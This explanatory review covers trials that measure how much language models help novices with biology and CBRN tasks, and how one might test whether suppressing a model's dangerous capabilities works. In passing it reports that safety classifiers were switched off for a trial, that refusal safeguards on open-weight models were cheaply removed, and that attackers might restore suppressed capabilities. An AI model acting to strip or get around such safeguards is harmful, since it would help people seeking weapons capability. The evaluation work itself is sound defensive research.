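Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to use the internet with language models blocked (76 people) or to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off (77 people). For eight weeks the participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, and worked without instruction on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

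The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant benefit from the models (p = 0.76).

The models may still have helped. The interval includes the possibility that they cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

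Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. On the task of growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the group with models, but these results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together, which estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so the estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, its upper limit makes a fivefold or tenfold effect on such tasks very unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025.

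This trial tested access to models, but no participant used a suppressed one, so it provides no direct evidence on whether suppression works. It does suggest that suppression could have removed little of the help novices got with the full sequence, because the models seem to have given them little to begin with. Suppression cannot take away more help than the original model gives, unless the suppressed model is worse than having no model at all.

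### Whether benchmark scores predict what people can do

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers recalls that o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The median forecast collected by Parry and colleagues was that 12 per cent of participants would succeed without models and 27 per cent with them. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent.

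Benchmark scores are a better guide when the task resembles a benchmark. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity questions at a computer, some for up to 13 hours. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But novices with models often did worse than the models alone, so their answers did not reflect everything the models could do.

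Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the benchmark results and their laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants with models requested the right ones no more often than those without. People may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, which counts against the idea that more use alone would have closed the gap.

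It is hard to infer from a drop in a benchmark score how much less a suppressed model helps people. If novices could not use the information in the original model, removing it does not reduce the help they get. A suppressed model may also lack facts that its users can find in a textbook within minutes. The inference is safer when the information is really gone from the model, because the model then cannot provide it, though users may still get the missing step from somewhere else.

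To learn how a model's scores relate to the help it gives people, researchers would need to measure both for many models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish three scores for each task, with confidence intervals: people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. If developers did this for original and suppressed models, others could check whether a 30-point fall in the model's score alone usually means a large fall in the score of people using it.

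### A trial that would test suppression

The basic design is simple. Researchers randomly assign people to the original model or the suppressed one, keep everything else the same, and compare how many succeed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

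Suppose 6.6 per cent succeed with the original model and suppression halves that to 3.3 per cent. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.0319) / 0.033² ≈ 670,

or about 1,340 people in all, almost nine times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The number depends heavily on how often people succeed and how much suppression changes that.

| Success with the original model | Success with the suppressed model | People needed in each group |
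|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 5.2% | 4,400 |
| 6.6% | 3.3% | 670 |
| 68.8% | 55.3% | 200 |
| 27% | 12% | 110 |

The first row uses the difference that Hong and colleagues observed, the third uses their rates for growing cells, and the last uses the median forecasts. Hong and colleagues had planned for an even larger difference and calculated that about 75 people in each group would be enough to detect it.

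In Hong and colleagues' laboratory, 6.6 per cent was the success rate with the internet alone. If people keep the internet, a suppressed model is unlikely to push them far below that rate, so the second row only makes sense for a task on which the internet alone gets 3.3 per cent or fewer of them to the end. A trial of suppression should therefore have a third group with no model. Call its success rate p₀. The share of the original model's help that suppression removes is

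(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − p₀).

Without the third group, a finding of no difference could mean either that suppression failed or that the original gave no help to remove. With the rates Hong and colleagues observed, p₁ − p₀ would be −1.4 points, so the share would be meaningless.

Researchers could need fewer people if they recorded how far each person gets instead of only who finishes. Intermediate steps are more common than complete successes, so each person provides more information. But this brings back part of the original problem, because the step reached is a proxy for finishing. Suppression might slow people down early on without changing how many eventually succeed.

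Choosing the task is harder than doing the arithmetic. Hong and colleagues had good reasons to use routine skills that biologists everywhere need. But a precise suppression method should leave a model's help with such skills intact, so a trial with harmless tasks could find no difference even if the method had removed everything dangerous. If success did fall, the cause might be damage to the model's help with legitimate biology. One solution is to suppress a harmless subject in the same way and test people on it. We would learn whether the method can stop people from getting help, but not whether the developer had applied it to the right dangerous material.

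The trial must also match how people will access the model. If a company runs the model on its own computers, participants should be free to reword their questions and try to get around the suppression. That isn't enough for an open-weight model, since Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards from several such models was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Those safeguards made the models refuse requests, and unlearning or filtering may be harder to undo. Even so, a fair trial of an open-weight model would give the second group a copy of the suppressed model after skilled attackers had tried to restore the capability.

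### The nearest existing trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier trials of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In one, Anthropic divided 30 experts into three groups in 2024 and used two versions of Claude 3, the ordinary one and a "helpful-only" one, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Comparing these two versions comes close to testing suppression by refusal training. Anthropic found no significant uplift. If the groups were equal in size, each had ten people, and the trial could reliably detect a difference in a yes-or-no outcome only if the groups differed by about 50 percentage points or more.

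Other trials by developers have been just as small. In 2025, Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people in each condition and only descriptive statistics. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared novices who had the model o1 and the internet with novices who had only the internet. Gupta and colleagues count five people in each group, and the pilot's researchers state that it was too small to give significant results.

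In a small trial, one person can decide the result. Suppose ten people use an original model and average a score of 6, while ten others use a suppressed model and average 1. Suppression seems to have removed most of the help, but one person could account for nearly all of the difference. If one person with the original model scored 50 and the other nine scored 10 in total, those nine would average about 1.1, close to the suppressed group's average.

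Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial with a model that had not yet been released. They had 527 people with limited training in the relevant science write attack plans, which experts scored without knowing which ones had involved a model. They compared plans written from scratch with and without the model. They also had some people write a plan without the model and revise it with the model the next day. To count as confirmed uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant in both comparisons and be at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

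Requiring both comparisons was sensible because the second is weak by itself. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra four hours of work.

This trial also casts doubt on judging help by the quality of a model's answers. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 68 per cent of the radiological ones, but uplift met the standard only in the radiological domain.

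Amazon then trained the model on adversarial examples related to the radiological results and updated the filter that checks its conversations. In a repeat of the evaluation, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a before-and-after test of suppression with people, but Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the repeat. They describe the original radiological result as only slightly above the threshold, so chance could have brought a second result below it with no change in the model. If the repeat was smaller, it would also have been less likely to find significant uplift. Randomly assigning people to the old and new models and testing the difference directly would have avoided both problems.

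Even then, Amazon could not have told whether the training or the filter was responsible. Mahato's study of safeguards shows how easy it is to credit the wrong part of a system. Two of its six combinations of a model and an added safeguard passed the test for telling risky requests from harmless ones. In both, the underlying Claude Opus service was already intervening more often on risky requests than on harmless ones, by 55.3 percentage points. One added safeguard narrowed that gap by 4.3 points, and the other left it unchanged.

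### What such trials cannot include

No ethics board would let volunteers carry out an attack to see whether it works. Gupta and colleagues therefore had experts estimate each plan's chance of success, and they acknowledge that these estimates are projections. Hong and colleagues had people do physical work with harmless organisms, but they supplied the materials and the laboratory and split the process into separate tasks. They did not test whether anyone could obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or put all the steps together. Volunteers may also be less persistent than a real attacker, who could spend months learning to use a model well. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

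Trials with experts would be harder still. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at designing something new is harder to define than success at following an established procedure. Results from novices may not apply to experts. Trained biologists can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they may get more from the original model, but they may also be better at filling the gaps that suppression leaves.

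Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A trial with 1,340 people would cost about $17 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of people, but it would probably cost less, since METR says most of the costs are fixed. Time is a bigger obstacle. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. This works if a company can strengthen its safeguards after a bad result. A company can't do that after publishing a model's weights, so trials of open-weight models would have to come before release.

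Estimating actual harm from a trial result still takes judgement. Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the laboratory trial's result, and 65 of the original 77 answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25 per cent of participants succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, they raised it to 0.7 per cent.

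The forecasters gave those answers for a world in which the leading models in general had become more helpful. If a developer suppressed the capability in only one model, a would-be attacker could switch to another. The answers therefore do not show that suppression which cut success with one model from 25 to 5 per cent would reduce the risk from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent.
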